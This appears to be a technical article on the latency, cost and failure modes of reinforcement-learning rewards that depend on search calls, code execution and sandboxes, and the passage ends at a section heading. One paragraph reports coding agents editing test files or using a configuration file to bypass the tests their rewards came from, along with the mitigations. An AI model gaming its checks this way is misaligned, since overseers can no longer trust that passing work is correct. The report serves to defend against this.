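# Latency, cost and tool failures when reinforcement learning rewards depend on search calls and code execution

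## External checks and where they sit in the training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it tries and then changing it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to write from huge bodies of text. In the easiest cases, such as mathematics problems with an answer key, the training program can score an answer itself by comparing it with the key, which takes almost no time or computation. Many tasks have no such key. A person or a tool has to look up the facts in a long factual answer, and software has to be run to find out whether it works.

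These tasks need an external check, meaning a search, code execution or other call outside the trainer whose result decides all or part of the reward (the number that scores an answer). The services that run these checks have queues, prices, outages and bugs. The trainer uses their results to update the model's weights, so a faulty search result can affect the weights in a single training step.

### One training step

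The policy is the model being trained. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including any tool calls. At each step, the trainer draws a batch of prompts and has the policy write several answers to each. The trainer scores every answer and converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an answer did than some baseline. It then updates the policy's weights, and the next step starts from the updated policy.

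Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, laid out this sequence for a method they named group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Its baseline is the average reward of the answers to the same prompt. For answer i, with reward r_i, the group-relative advantage is

```
A_i = (r_i − mean) / std
```

where the mean and the standard deviation run over all the answers sampled for that prompt.

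If four of eight answers to a prompt are correct (reward 1) and four are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Every token in an answer is assigned that answer's advantage, so the update makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely.

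This calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides the squared deviations by 8. *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a paper on locating findings in medical images, uses this form of the formula, with a small constant under the square root to prevent division by zero. Code that divides by 7 would give about ±0.94. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) omits the division by the standard deviation, which would give the same eight answers +0.5 and −0.5.

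Under this formula, if all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out. If only one of the eight is marked correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so that answer gets an advantage of roughly +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. A checker that wrongly passes one answer in an otherwise failing group therefore affects the policy more than any of the four genuine passes in the evenly split group. The mean and standard deviation also require all eight rewards, so one late check can delay the advantages for the other seven answers.

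Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method, trains a second network, the value function or critic, to predict the reward still to come at each point in the text. PPO uses those predictions as the baseline instead of the group average. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and GRPO avoids having to train it. However, the KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent coding model trained with PPO because the software around the model often splits one session into several samples with different beginnings, which makes a group average hard to define.

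Both methods are on-policy in the classification of Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, meaning they update the policy from fresh rollouts. The answers don't exist until the policy writes them, so checking them is part of the training run and counts toward its running time.

### Inside the rollout or inside the reward

A training system can call an outside service while the policy is still working on its answer, or after the answer is complete. The policy receives the result only if the call comes during the rollout.

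*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) runs searches during the rollout. The policy answers factual questions, and generation stops whenever it writes a search query. The system runs the query, appends the retrieved passages to the text so far, and lets the policy continue until it gives an answer or reaches its action limit. The loss, which drives the weight update, excludes the retrieved tokens because the policy did not write them. The reward is an exact string match between the policy's final answer and the reference answer, so computing it requires no outside service.

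Chen and colleagues do the reverse. They train a model to write long factual answers and give it no search tool. When an answer is complete, a separate language model breaks it into individual claims, a program looks for evidence on Google through an interface called Serper, and the language model judges whether the evidence supports each claim. With T claims in all, of which F have support, a properly formatted answer earns

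```
R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J
```

The first term is factual precision (the 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims), and the second rewards detail. J is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues added the J term because of an early model's answer to a question about who Leon Wildes was. The model said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

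The main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. Across six sets of test questions, it averaged about 29 supported claims and 11 unsupported ones per answer. An answer with those counts that also won the comparison would receive a reward of 29/41 + 0.1, or about 0.81. If the searches for four of the 29 supported claims came back empty and the judge marked those claims unsupported, the reward would drop to 25/41 + 0.1, or about 0.71. That loss is roughly as large as the entire relevance bonus, and nothing in the answer caused it. The policy gets no error message and cannot search again, because it has already finished writing.

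Code execution offers the same choice. In the simplest arrangement, the policy writes a complete answer, the trainer sends it to a sandbox server, and the results go into the reward. *Code-A1* (2026) does this with a ten-second execution limit. A sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine for running model-written code. The isolation matters because nobody has vetted the code, and training can involve running thousands of such scripts in parallel, as Google's tutorial *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* explains.

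Coding agents, which work on a whole repository over many turns, usually make external calls both during the rollout and when the reward is computed. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) describes a system that trains a model to resolve reported issues in software projects. During the rollout, the policy works in a container through up to 100 alternating model calls and commands, and reads what each command prints. Afterwards, the system starts another instance of the same container and runs unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. If the policy's patch is correct, the reward is 1.

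The same test can run both during the rollout and in the trainer's check after the agent submits. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an account of training an open coding agent, reports that the agent learned to find and run a repository's existing tests before submitting a patch. If a test fails during the rollout, the agent can read the error message and fix the bug, but if it fails in the trainer's check, the reward is zero and the episode is already over.

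Engineers have reason to keep the final tests out of the policy's reach, because a policy that can alter its grader may learn to do that instead of the task. In *Sandman*, a paper on Amazon's sandbox service for this kind of training, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier agent that used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. They now extract the agent's patch, leave out files of that sort, and grade the patch in a separate sandbox. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found agents editing test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4% before they withheld the tests until grading. The system in *Train What You Deploy* (2026) injects the checker into the sandbox after the agent exits, runs it, and deletes it. Even with these measures, the policy can slowly learn what the checker accepts through updates to its weights, and if the checker consistently misses some kind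 of error, the policy will learn to exploit that.

The effect of a fault also depends on where the call is made. During the rollout, a bad result becomes part of the text the policy continues from. Sometimes the policy can recover by repeating the command, but in the worst cases the KwaiKAT Team found, a single sandbox fault left the policy with empty observations for about the next 40 steps. When the call is part of the reward calculation, a bad result directly affects the advantage without changing the text.

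Published timings also need careful reading, because they may leave out reward computation. Graviet, Pesut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure the delay that the execution system adds while the agent works, excluding model inference and reward computation. Even if that delay is short, the unit tests at the end could still take ten minutes.

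### The running example: 512 answers per step

We can use one example to compare delays, prices and failure rates. Suppose each training step uses 64 prompts with 8 answers per prompt, so the trainer must check 64 × 8 = 512 answers before it has a full set of rewards. This is a realistic size. Together AI used the same numbers in its final training run and started 512 containers in parallel at every step. NVIDIA's case study also uses 512 answers, from 16 prompts with 32 rollouts each. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, a training guide for its Nemotron 3 Super model, sets 64 prompts with 16 answers each, or 1,024 answers.

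The 512 answers go to reward workers, processes that compute rewards separately from text generation and weight updates. Ding's *Reward Loop* describes how the open-source training library verl does this. A manager divides the batch into chunks and gives one to each worker, which runs the checks in its chunk concurrently. With eight workers, each would have 64 answers in progress at once. The number of workers is configurable, but adding more won't speed up searches if the search provider is already at its limit.

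A single answer can also require more than one call. If the agent works in one sandbox and the tests run in another, 512 coding answers require 1,024 sandboxes per step. NVIDIA roughly estimates one processor core per running task, so running 512 tasks at once would take about 512 cores. Checking claims adds much more work. Chen and colleagues' model produced about 40 claims per answer on their test questions, and at that rate 512 answers contain about 20,000 claims. This work repeats at every step. Together AI trained for 200 steps, which at 512 answers per step comes to 102,400 answers.

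### How a check goes wrong

At this volume, rare faults turn up at every step. If one check in a hundred fails, about five of the 512 answers are affected each time. Real rates can be far higher: when the KwaiKAT Team audited a sample of its early rollouts, roughly 16% contained at least one failure that came from the sandbox and not from the policy. A check can let the trainer down in these ways:

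- It is slow, like the original version of the claim checker that Chen and colleagues use, which needed about two minutes for an answer before they rewrote it.
- The provider refuses it because the trainer has exceeded a rate limit, a cap on requests, tokens or simultaneous calls, and the trainer gets an error code (usually HTTP 429, "too many requests") where it expected a result.
- It crashes, as happened to Together AI when thousands of containers from parallel experiments overloaded Docker, the software that ran them, and the trainer has to decide what to do with an answer that nobody has judged.
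- It is silently wrong, returning a normal-looking result that happens to be false, as could occur in an earlier version of Amazon's service, where a garbled status message might report a failed command as a success.
- It has changed since yesterday, because a search engine now returns different pages for the same query or the tests run under different conditions, and Yan and colleagues found 15 of 500 reference patches whose verdict depended on the conditions of execution.

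## Waiting time and asynchronous reward workers

In synchronous training, the trainer cannot update the weights until every answer in the batch has a reward. *DORA* (2026), a paper on a large-scale training system, describes this as a strict barrier between rollout and training. Even if all 512 checks in the running example run at once, the step lasts until the slowest one finishes.

### How one slow check delays 512 answers

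Suppose 99% of checks take 5 seconds and the other 1% take a minute. The average check then takes 5.55 seconds. If each check is slow with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a batch of n checks contains at least one slow check is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.99^512 ≈ 0.994
```

So 99.4% of steps have to wait a full minute for their rewards. The slow checks raise the average checking time by only 11% but make the wait about twelve times as long. They would add about three hours to a 200-step run. If slow checks were ten times rarer, at one in a thousand, 40% of steps would still contain one.

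The calculation assumes that slow checks occur independently. If they occur together, for example because the search provider is overloaded during one step in a hundred, the same 1% of slow checks delays only 1% of the steps. The calculation also assumes that all 512 checks can run at once. With fewer slots, the wait is at least the total checking time divided by the number of slots. These checks take about 2,840 seconds in total, so 32 slots would need at least 89 seconds, and the queue would then affect the wait more than the slowest check would.

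Computing rewards accounts for only part of the waiting time. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training system, reports that the rollout stage takes over 70% of total training time and that much of the hardware is idle while the longest rollouts finish. In *LEGO-RL*, the agent's own work takes up most of a trial. Sandbox setup and verification take relatively little time on average but occasionally take very long. Faster verification therefore shortens a training step only if the trainer was waiting for it. Yan and colleagues made grading sandboxes available sooner by starting them in advance, but their paired runs did not establish a steady-state training speed-up.

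### Parallel work inside one check

The simplest remedy is to make each check faster. VeriScore, the claim checker that Chen and colleagues adapted, originally took about two minutes per answer because it ran mostly in sequence, extracting claims one sentence at a time. That speed is tolerable for evaluating a finished model, but a 200-step training run would spend at least 6.7 hours waiting for rewards, even with enough capacity to check all 512 answers in each step at once.

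Their version, Scalable VeriScore, parallelizes the work at three points:

- It sends the requests for all the sentences in an answer to the language model as one batch, and the model extracts the claims.
- It searches for evidence with non-blocking calls, which means that the program sends the next query without waiting for the previous result.
- It sends all the claims and their evidence back to the language model as another batch for verification.

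A pool of workers running Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct handles both extraction and verification, and the serving software spreads requests over several copies of the model. The average time per answer fell to under 5 seconds. At that speed, the 200-step run would spend about 17 minutes waiting for rewards.

The reward formula and the learning algorithm stay the same. Chen and colleagues still used the original VeriScore for their final evaluation, which made their results comparable with earlier work and gave partial evidence that the policy had not simply adapted to the version used in training.

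Even with parallel calls, a step still needs roughly 20,000 searches at about 40 claims per answer, and they arrive in a much shorter burst. One slow search also delays the reward for its whole answer, just as one slow answer delays a synchronous step. If 1% of searches were slow, a third of all 40-claim answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33). To keep the share of slow answers at 1%, no more than about one search in 4,000 could be slow. The 5-second average is a large improvement, but the length of a synchronous step depends on its slowest searches.

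### Scoring answers as they finish

Rollouts end at different times, and a trainer that waits for all of them before starting the checks wastes the time in between. If answer i takes g_i seconds to generate and c_i seconds to check, and the checks don't compete for capacity, the two schedules take

```
score after all rollouts end:     max(g_i) + max(c_i)
score each answer when it ends:   max(g_i + c_i)
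```

Suppose the longest rollout takes 300 seconds and its check takes 5, while another rollout finishes at 200 seconds and needs a 60-second check. If scoring starts only after the last rollout ends, the rewards are complete at 360 seconds. Sending each rollout to a reward worker as soon as it ends reduces this to 305 seconds, because the 60-second check finishes while the longest rollout is still running.

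A slow check can now delay the step only if its rollout ended in about the last minute. If 50 of the 512 rollouts end that late, the chance of a delay falls from 99.4% to about 40%. The benefit shrinks when the answers that take longest to write also take longest to check. This seems likely for factual answers, since longer ones usually contain more claims.

The Reward Loop in verl, which Ding documents, supports both schedules. Rewards that come from rules or outside calls can start as soon as a rollout ends. For a separately trained reward model, the timing depends on where the model runs. In the default colocate mode, it shares hardware with the policy, so all rollouts must finish before it can start. In standalone mode, it has its own hardware and can score each answer immediately.

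Each reward worker contains a reward manager, which controls how the scoring function runs. The basic manager, `naive`, just calls the function, and `dapo` adds a penalty for overlong answers. The `limit` manager caps the number of simultaneous calls, for services with rate limits, and `remote` runs the scoring function in a separate process, which suits checks that need a lot of processor time.

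Developers can write the scoring function in ordinary or asynchronous form, and Ding recommends the asynchronous form for outside calls and sandboxes. An asynchronous function gives up control while it waits for a reply, so the worker can start other checks. The code that scores a batch still collects all its results before returning any. The trainer receives the same 512 answers and rewards, and the learning algorithm does not change.

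### Sharing external resources between jobs

Hardware reserved for rewards can sit idle much of the time because demand comes in bursts. *RollArt* (2025), a paper on a training system that spreads the stages over different machines, describes a coding run that reserved four of 32 GPUs for a language model that computed rewards. Those four GPUs averaged 7.4% utilization. The paper recommends serverless workers for such rewards, which a cloud service starts on demand and removes when the burst is over.

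In *ARL-Tangram*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a scheduler from Peking University and Xiaomi that shares this hardware between jobs. They found similar waste in their own training. The GPUs running twelve models that supplied rewards were less than 3% active on average. In a coding job, each container kept its processor cores for the whole rollout, but the agent used the environment for only 47% of that time. The cores sat idle for the rest, while the policy generated text.

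ARL-Tangram assigns resources to single actions. An action is one uninterrupted outside call, such as a shell command, a web search or a request to a reward model. All jobs send their actions to a common queue, and each action comes with a list of what it needs, including cores, memory, GPUs and search quota. The scheduler takes actions in order of arrival so that none waits indefinitely. For actions that can run in parallel, it also decides how many cores or GPUs to assign. It estimates the running time on m units as

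```
duration(m) = T / (E(m) · m)
```

where T is the time on a single unit and E(m) is the efficiency, between 0 and 1. A test suite that takes 160 seconds on one core would take 160 / (0.8 × 8) = 25 seconds on eight cores at 80% efficiency.

The scheduler tries to minimize the sum of all completion times, including queueing and running. It first considers starting as many waiting actions as will fit, then tests whether holding back the last one and giving its share to the others would lower the total. For example, two test suites might each need 80 seconds on one core, with eight cores available that can split the work perfectly. If each suite gets four cores, both finish after 20 seconds and the total is 40. If the first suite gets all eight, it finishes after 10 seconds and the second after 20, so the total is 30. This helps if a rollout is waiting for the first suite's result, because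 the policy can resume writing sooner. The trainer gains nothing if both suites are final reward checks in a synchronous step, because it still waits 20 seconds for the second one.

A separate manager handles each kind of resource. For code, the system raises a container's processor limit just before each command and takes the cores back afterwards, but leaves its memory in place so that the environment keeps its state. For reward models, it keeps copies in main memory and loads them onto a GPU when a request arrives. For web searches, it only limits the number of simultaneous calls and the total use of each quota.

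Xiao and colleagues compared ARL-Tangram with baselines they designed separately for each job. For coding, the baseline was Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers on a cluster, with a fixed allocation for each rollout. ARL-Tangram cut average action time by a factor of 4.3, with environment commands 9.0 times faster and reward computation 2.8 times faster. The whole training step became 1.4 times faster, which is roughly what one would expect. If outside actions take 47% of a rollout and become 4.3 times faster, the rollout becomes only about 1.6 times faster, and the step also includes the weight update.

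For a search agent, steps became 1.5 times faster, mostly because of traffic control. The baseline let every rollout call the search services independently and retry up to three times. Frequent failures made rollouts useless and lengthened the step. On a third job, which used many reward models, step time improved little because it depended on the longest rollouts. The largest hardware saving came from ten reward services, which ran on 29% of the GPUs the baseline needed for the same average action time.

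Sharing hardware does not add capacity. When Xiao and colleagues increased the batch on the job with many reward models from 2,048 to 3,072 rollouts, average queueing time rose from about an eighth of the running time to more than 20 times it. Restoring models to GPUs also added overhead of about 25% of the running time or more, compared with 2 to 3% for code.

This scheduling does not change the learning algorithm, but it may change some rewards. The system replaces the usual test command with one that runs tests in parallel on several cores. Tests that share files or depend on running in a certain order could then produce different results, so engineers would need to confirm that the known correct solutions still pass.

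### Training ahead of slow rollouts

With faster checks, immediate scoring or shared hardware, the trainer still has to wait for the whole batch to finish. Asynchronous training removes this wait. The trainer updates the weights using whatever answers are ready, while the rollout workers keep generating and slower rollouts and checks continue. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reward models that write out their judgments, describes a mild form in which reward queries run during policy optimization.

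Separating the hardware does not remove the wait if the trainer still waits for complete batches. *Laminar* (2025), which describes another training system, attributes the limited benefits of several asynchronous systems to this batch-oriented design. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible design, in which a single setting controls how far generation and training may get out of sync. On a 4-billion-parameter model, its fully asynchronous mode was 1.76 times as fast as training with shared hardware, and all its modes reached the same reward level.

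Asynchronous workers introduce staleness, the number of weight updates between generating a rollout and training on it. The advantage formula assumes that the answers reflect the current policy's behavior. A stale answer came from an older policy, so the update may correct behavior that the current policy no longer shows. *Part II* warns that synchronous algorithms such as PPO can become unstable, and the policy can even collapse, when the trainer applies them to old data without a correction.

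Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, split staleness into two parts. If a rollout has T tokens, the policy wrote token t at version v_t, the rollout finished at version c, and the trainer uses it at version j, then

```
average staleness = (1/T) · Σ (c − v_t)  +  (j − c)
                       generation            waiting
```

Suppose the policy writes half of an answer at version 10 and half at version 12, and the trainer uses the answer at version 15. Generation staleness is 1 (the average of 2 and 0), waiting staleness is 3, and the total is 4.

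A slow search during the rollout raises generation staleness, because the tokens before it are older by the time the answer is complete. A slow check after the rollout raises waiting staleness. In Li and colleagues' timing comparison, an asynchronous update took about 26 seconds. At that rate, a one-minute check would make an answer more than two versions older, and the original two-minute VeriScore would add between four and five versions.

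In controlled runs, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and varied the maximum staleness they would accept. Looser limits slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of eight updates. But a tight limit can cause delays. Li and colleagues point out that *DORA* keeps a limited window of policy versions and moves it forward only after collecting every rollout from the oldest version. A single very slow check could then hold everything up again.

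Their own method, PACE, controls staleness by rejecting some finished rollouts. When generation is faster than training, finished answers pile up and grow older without making the trainer any faster. If 48 groups of answers are waiting and each update uses 12, a new group will wait about four updates. PACE sets a target size for this pool and calculates the share to reject as

```
rejection rate = (pool size − target) / pool size
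```

with a minimum of zero, and smooths the result over time. With 48 groups and a target of 36, the rate is 25%.

PACE decides which rollouts to reject by adding waiting staleness to a discounted generation staleness. The discount depends on how much the policy's probabilities for the tokens already written have changed. If they have barely changed, generation staleness counts very little. Long rollouts on hard problems often span several updates, so rejecting rollouts on age alone would leave the trainer with too many short, easy examples.

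On six GPUs, an update took 97.01 seconds with synchronous training, 26.19 with unfiltered asynchronous training and 28.22 with PACE. The next table gives the average accuracy that Li and colleagues report over six mathematics benchmarks. M2PO is an earlier method that limits the influence of tokens whose probabilities have changed most.

| Method | One answer, no tools (Qwen3-8B) | Several turns with code execution (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) |
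|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.07% | 45.06% |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 36.34% | 29.24% |
| M2PO | 38.82% | 39.07% |
| PACE, plain staleness | 39.20% | 45.82% |
| PACE, discounted staleness | 41.29% | 47.91% |

Unfiltered asynchronous training lost about 5 percentage points without tools and about 16 with them. PACE recovered the loss in both settings. With tools, most of the benefit came from its simpler version, which counts all staleness equally. Each row shows the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, chosen by its average on the same benchmarks, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

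Time per update also overstates the gain, because an update on older data can improve the policy less than one on fresh data. PACE updates were 3.4 times as fast as synchronous ones, but matching the accuracy of synchronous training took 47.1% less GPU time, equivalent to a speed-up of about 1.9 times. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 8-billion-parameter runs used a different number of GPUs from the timing test.

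In the tests without tools, a program compared each answer with a known solution, so the saving came from uneven generation times. The saving might differ when reward calls are slow. PACE can shorten the time that finished answers spend in the pool, but it cannot make a search provider reply sooner. If waiting time includes checking time, as its definition implies, PACE would also tend to reject the answers that take longest to check. For a claim checker, these may well be the most detailed answers. PACE does not change the reward, advantage or loss formulas, but it does change which answers the policy learns from.

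### Training without waiting for the group

GRPO still has a smaller barrier in asynchronous training, because it can't compute a group's average until every reward in that group arrives. With eight answers per prompt, if 1% of checks are slow, about 7.7% of groups contain at least one slow check, or about five of the 64 groups in the running example.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, avoid this by generating only one answer per prompt. The trainer takes the next B answers to finish, whatever their prompts, and subtracts the average reward of the whole batch:

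```
A_i = R_i − (1/B) · Σ R_j
```

This baseline is less precise than a group average because it doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. If half the answers in the batch are correct, a correct answer gets an advantage of +0.5, even on a prompt that the policy nearly always solves. In a group of eight with seven correct answers, a correct one would get only +0.125 before dividing by the standard deviation. But with the batch baseline, 512 answers can cover 512 different prompts, and no answer has to be held until others to the same prompt finish.

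FlashREINFORCE makes two corrections for stale answers. It weights each token by the probability the current policy gives it, divided by the probability at the time of writing. It also rejects a whole rollout if these probabilities have moved too far on average. For a token whose probability was p and is now q, the distance is

```
d = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))
```

A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 gives a distance of about 0.02. A rollout with that average distance would pass the default threshold of 0.05 but fail the thresholds in the published experiments, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.01. The method also averages the loss within each rollout before averaging over the batch. Without this step, long failures get too much weight. When Hu and colleagues removed this step from a tool-use run, the share of answers that reached the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% within about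 150 updates.

One experiment tested whether using one answer per prompt hurts accuracy by comparing 128 prompts with one answer each against 32 prompts with four each. Both versions used the same model and loss, with staleness of about four updates. Over 30 evaluations, the single-answer version was ahead by an average of 0.43 percentage points, but late in training the four-answer version was ahead by 0.22. Both gaps are smaller than the normal variation between checkpoints.

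Rejecting stale rollouts made a difference only in long runs. After about 5,900 updates, the model scored 33.7% on two mathematics competitions with the rejection rule and 30.6% without it. Hu and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model at a staleness of about eight. With a Python tool available, it averaged 67.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3% for GRPO at a staleness of about one.

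These comparisons measure accuracy when both methods get the same number of rollouts. They support the claim that a trainer can give up the group without losing much accuracy, but they do not measure how much time this saves when checks are slow. FlashREINFORCE also changes the algorithm much more than PACE does, replacing the baseline, the loss and the rule for admitting data. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains on single rollouts, but uses a critic as the baseline.

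### The bias towards fast actions

An asynchronous trainer updates the policy on whichever actions finish first, so the policy may learn to favor quick actions even when slow ones earn higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) reports this in agents that write programs to train other models. On one text-classification task, the agent's programs ran much faster as training went on. The agent ended up using a simple linear model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs could score higher.

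They explain the bias by counting samples. In a period T, a system collects about

```
n_x ≈ π(x) · T / Δt_x
```

samples of action x, where π(x) is the probability that the policy chooses x and Δt_x is its running time. If the policy chooses a 10-second program and a 100-second program equally often, the formula gives ten times as many samples of the fast program. Its share of the total gradient is then ten times as large, even if both programs have the same advantage.

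To correct this, Yang and colleagues multiply each action's contribution by its running time:

```
gradient = E[ Σ Δt_k · ∇ log π(a_k | s_k) · A(s_k, a_k) ]
```

Here a_k is the action, s_k is the situation in which the policy chose it, and A is the advantage. In practice they divide each running time by the batch average so that the updates do not become too large. In a batch with ten 10-second programs and one 100-second program, the average time is 18.2 seconds, so each fast program gets a weight of 0.55 and the slow one gets 5.5. The ten fast programs together then have the same weight as the slow one. Unlike the other remedies, this one changes the gradient.

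With this weighting, the agent found slower programs that scored higher, such as ones using gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. Its programs' average running time still tended to fall during training, so the weighting reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The trained 3-billion-parameter model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22% across 12 tasks, but that result includes partial credit and a self-improvement prompt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

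The counting argument works for asynchronous systems in which each kind of action has a fixed share of the running time, for instance if half the workers run only fast programs. But in many systems, a worker chooses a new action as soon as it finishes the last one. It starts both kinds equally often, so over a long period it also finishes them equally often. In 1,100 seconds it would complete about ten of each. Weighting by duration would then give the slow programs ten times too much influence.

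Even in that arrangement, the first results are strongly biased toward fast programs. If 128 workers begin together, the fast programs return after 10 seconds and the slow ones after 100. Before the first slow result arrives, the workers will have returned nearly 128 fast ones, almost a full batch. Updates from such batches can change the policy before it has learned anything about slow actions. Timeouts and staleness limits can prolong the bias by discarding slow results.

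Two recent model reports describe this bias mainly as a start-up problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes options to discard short answers that return early and to limit how many rollouts from each dataset run at once. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting the waiting rollouts by length and drawing each batch from across the range. These methods make the early batches more representative without giving slow actions extra weight for the rest of the run.

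Whether slow actions should get extra weight depends on why they are slow. A program that trains a better model may need the time, though time also costs money. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) penalizes running time, and the penalty for an invalid submission is the estimated reward rate multiplied by the maximum running time. With a search call, most of the delay may come from the provider and be unrelated to what the policy wrote. If the trainer weighted answers by measured time, an answer whose search took 60 seconds would count twelve times as much as the same answer with a 5-second search.

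## Creating, recovering and cleaning up sandboxes

For coding tasks, most outside calls go to a sandbox. Before the agent can run its first command, the cluster must fetch the task's software, start a container and confirm that it works. After the commands and tests finish, the system must delete the container.

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines the delay that this machinery adds to one rollout as

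```
tax = T_create + T_ready + Σ T_action,i + T_orchestration
```

T_create is the time to provision the sandbox, and T_ready is the further wait until the first command can run. T_action,i is the time the system spends on action i, and T_orchestration is the delay added by the software that coordinates the work. The first two delays occur once per rollout, so they matter most when the rollout is short, while each action adds to the total. The formula has no term for deleting the sandbox or recovering from a crash.

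The study ran the same scripted coding work on single containers, hosted sandboxes, containers under Kubernetes, and cloud virtual machines. Cold-start times differed by a factor of up to 110, with the hosted sandbox fastest and the virtual machine slowest. When the script also cloned a repository, applied a patch and ran tests, the gap between those two shrank to about 1.9, because the work itself now took up most of the time. A rollout of 150 steps took 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 on the slowest. The worker time for N rollouts of L seconds each is

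```
worker-hours = N · L / 3600
```

so the slowest system needs 5,316 more worker-hours per million rollouts. In the running example, with 102,400 rollouts, the difference would be about 543 worker-hours. If all 512 rollouts in a step ran in parallel and the trainer waited for them, each step would take 19 seconds longer, or about an hour over 200 steps.

All five authors work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, the category with the fastest cold starts. The study leaves out inference and rewards, so it can't show what share of a training step the tax takes up. Yan and colleagues provide some evidence from 3,734 training steps with Amazon's Sandman service. Waiting for a rollout sandbox took at most 0.9% of step time, and waiting for a fresh grading sandbox took 4.5 to 6.8%. Running the tests took 8 to 11% with one test suite and 38% in a production campaign that used up to two suites.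 Their trainer was asynchronous, which hides some of these delays, so the shares could be larger in a synchronous one.

### Image pulls and creation requests

A container starts from an image, a packaged file system that holds the repository and the software it needs. Each coding task usually has its own image. For images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB, Yan and colleagues measured a median creation time of 4.1 seconds when the machine already had the image and 17.4 seconds when it had to download the image first. Machines keep images on their local disks until space runs short.

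Engineers can refer to an image by a tag, which may later point to a newer version, or by a digest, which identifies its exact contents. Amazon's training runs used digests so that the agent's sandbox and the grading sandbox had identical software. The registry can still delete an image that is referenced by digest. In some earlier runs, sandbox creation failed because a base image had expired.

When Kubernetes receives a request to create a sandbox, it checks the request, chooses a machine, assigns a network address and starts the container. All jobs on the cluster share these steps, so requests can back up even when plenty of processors are free. Demand is also very uneven. One of Amazon's training campaigns averaged 1.8 creation requests per second but reached 132 in one second when two runs started together. Another time, an evaluation that sent its requests without any limit disrupted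 the admission checks for other jobs as well.

Sandman now uses a token bucket to pace its creation requests. The bucket gains tokens at a fixed rate up to a maximum, each request uses one, and requests wait when the bucket is empty. At the current setting of 20 tokens per second, sending the 512 requests in the running example from one bucket would take about 25 seconds. Each bucket has its own limit and there is no limit across all jobs, so many jobs starting at once could still overload the cluster.

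Yan and colleagues tested this with bursts of 10,000 requests from 16 client processes. They compared Sandman with agent-sandbox, an open-source sandbox manager for Kubernetes. They counted a sandbox as usable once its first command succeeded.

| Client settings | Usable sandboxes | Time to deliver all | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandman, default | 10,000 | 308 s | 0 |
| agent-sandbox, default | 1,124 | – | 2,570 |
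| agent-sandbox with retries | 6,459 | – | 2,913 |
| agent-sandbox with retries and pacing | 10,000 | 576 s | 0 |

The three agent-sandbox rows are the best evidence for pacing, although each comes from a single run. Retries alone left more than a third of the requests without a usable sandbox, and adding pacing fixed this. The evidence that Sandman is faster is weaker. When agent-sandbox used one client process instead of 16, it delivered all the requested sandboxes in 259 to 301 seconds over four runs, while Sandman took 237 to 282 seconds over three runs. Yan and colleagues also spent more effort tuning their own system. The test used small sandboxes whose images were already on the machines.

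Startup also depends on how the sandboxes are distributed across machines. In a batch of 1,000, the default scheduler put up to 65 on one machine, and 254 failed to get a network address at the first attempt. When Sandman had the scheduler spread them out, no machine received more than three and none failed. The 99th percentile of startup time was 8 seconds with spreading and 57 seconds without. The comparison used only one pair of batches, run one after the other, so conditions on the cluster may have changed in between.

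Sandman created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of production, about 26,000 per run. Those runs used earlier versions of Sandman that lacked pacing. In one campaign, 12 of the 39 runs had problems with admission checks, and only 69.5% of the campaign's recorded starts obtained a sandbox, counting each retry as a new start. The rate in the other 27 runs was 99.7%.

The peak of 11,858 simultaneous sandboxes came from a later, paced scale-up. None of the 38,377 creation requests in the scale-up and its related checks produced an admission error. But each sandbox had only a tenth of a processor core and 128 MiB of memory, compared with the usual two cores and 8 GiB for coding tasks. The scale-up therefore tested the request path much more than the cluster's capacity for real work.

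### Readiness checks

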